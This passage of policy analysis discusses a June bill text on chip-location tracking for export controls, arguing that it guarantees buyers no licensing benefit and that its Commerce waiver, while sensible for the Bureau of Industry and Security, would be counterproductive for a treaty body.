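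Supporters expect tracking to make some sales easier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more partners. The June text asks Commerce to recommend such changes but guarantees buyers nothing, so a data centre in Malaysia that installed the software could still need the same licence as before. The offer would be more convincing if Commerce tied a specific benefit, such as faster approval, to passing the checks.

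The June text also allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with foreign chips that escape the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The waiver is a sensible way for BIS to guard against losing the market, but it would be counterproductive for a treaty body, because checks on American chips could end just as untracked foreign chips became plentiful.
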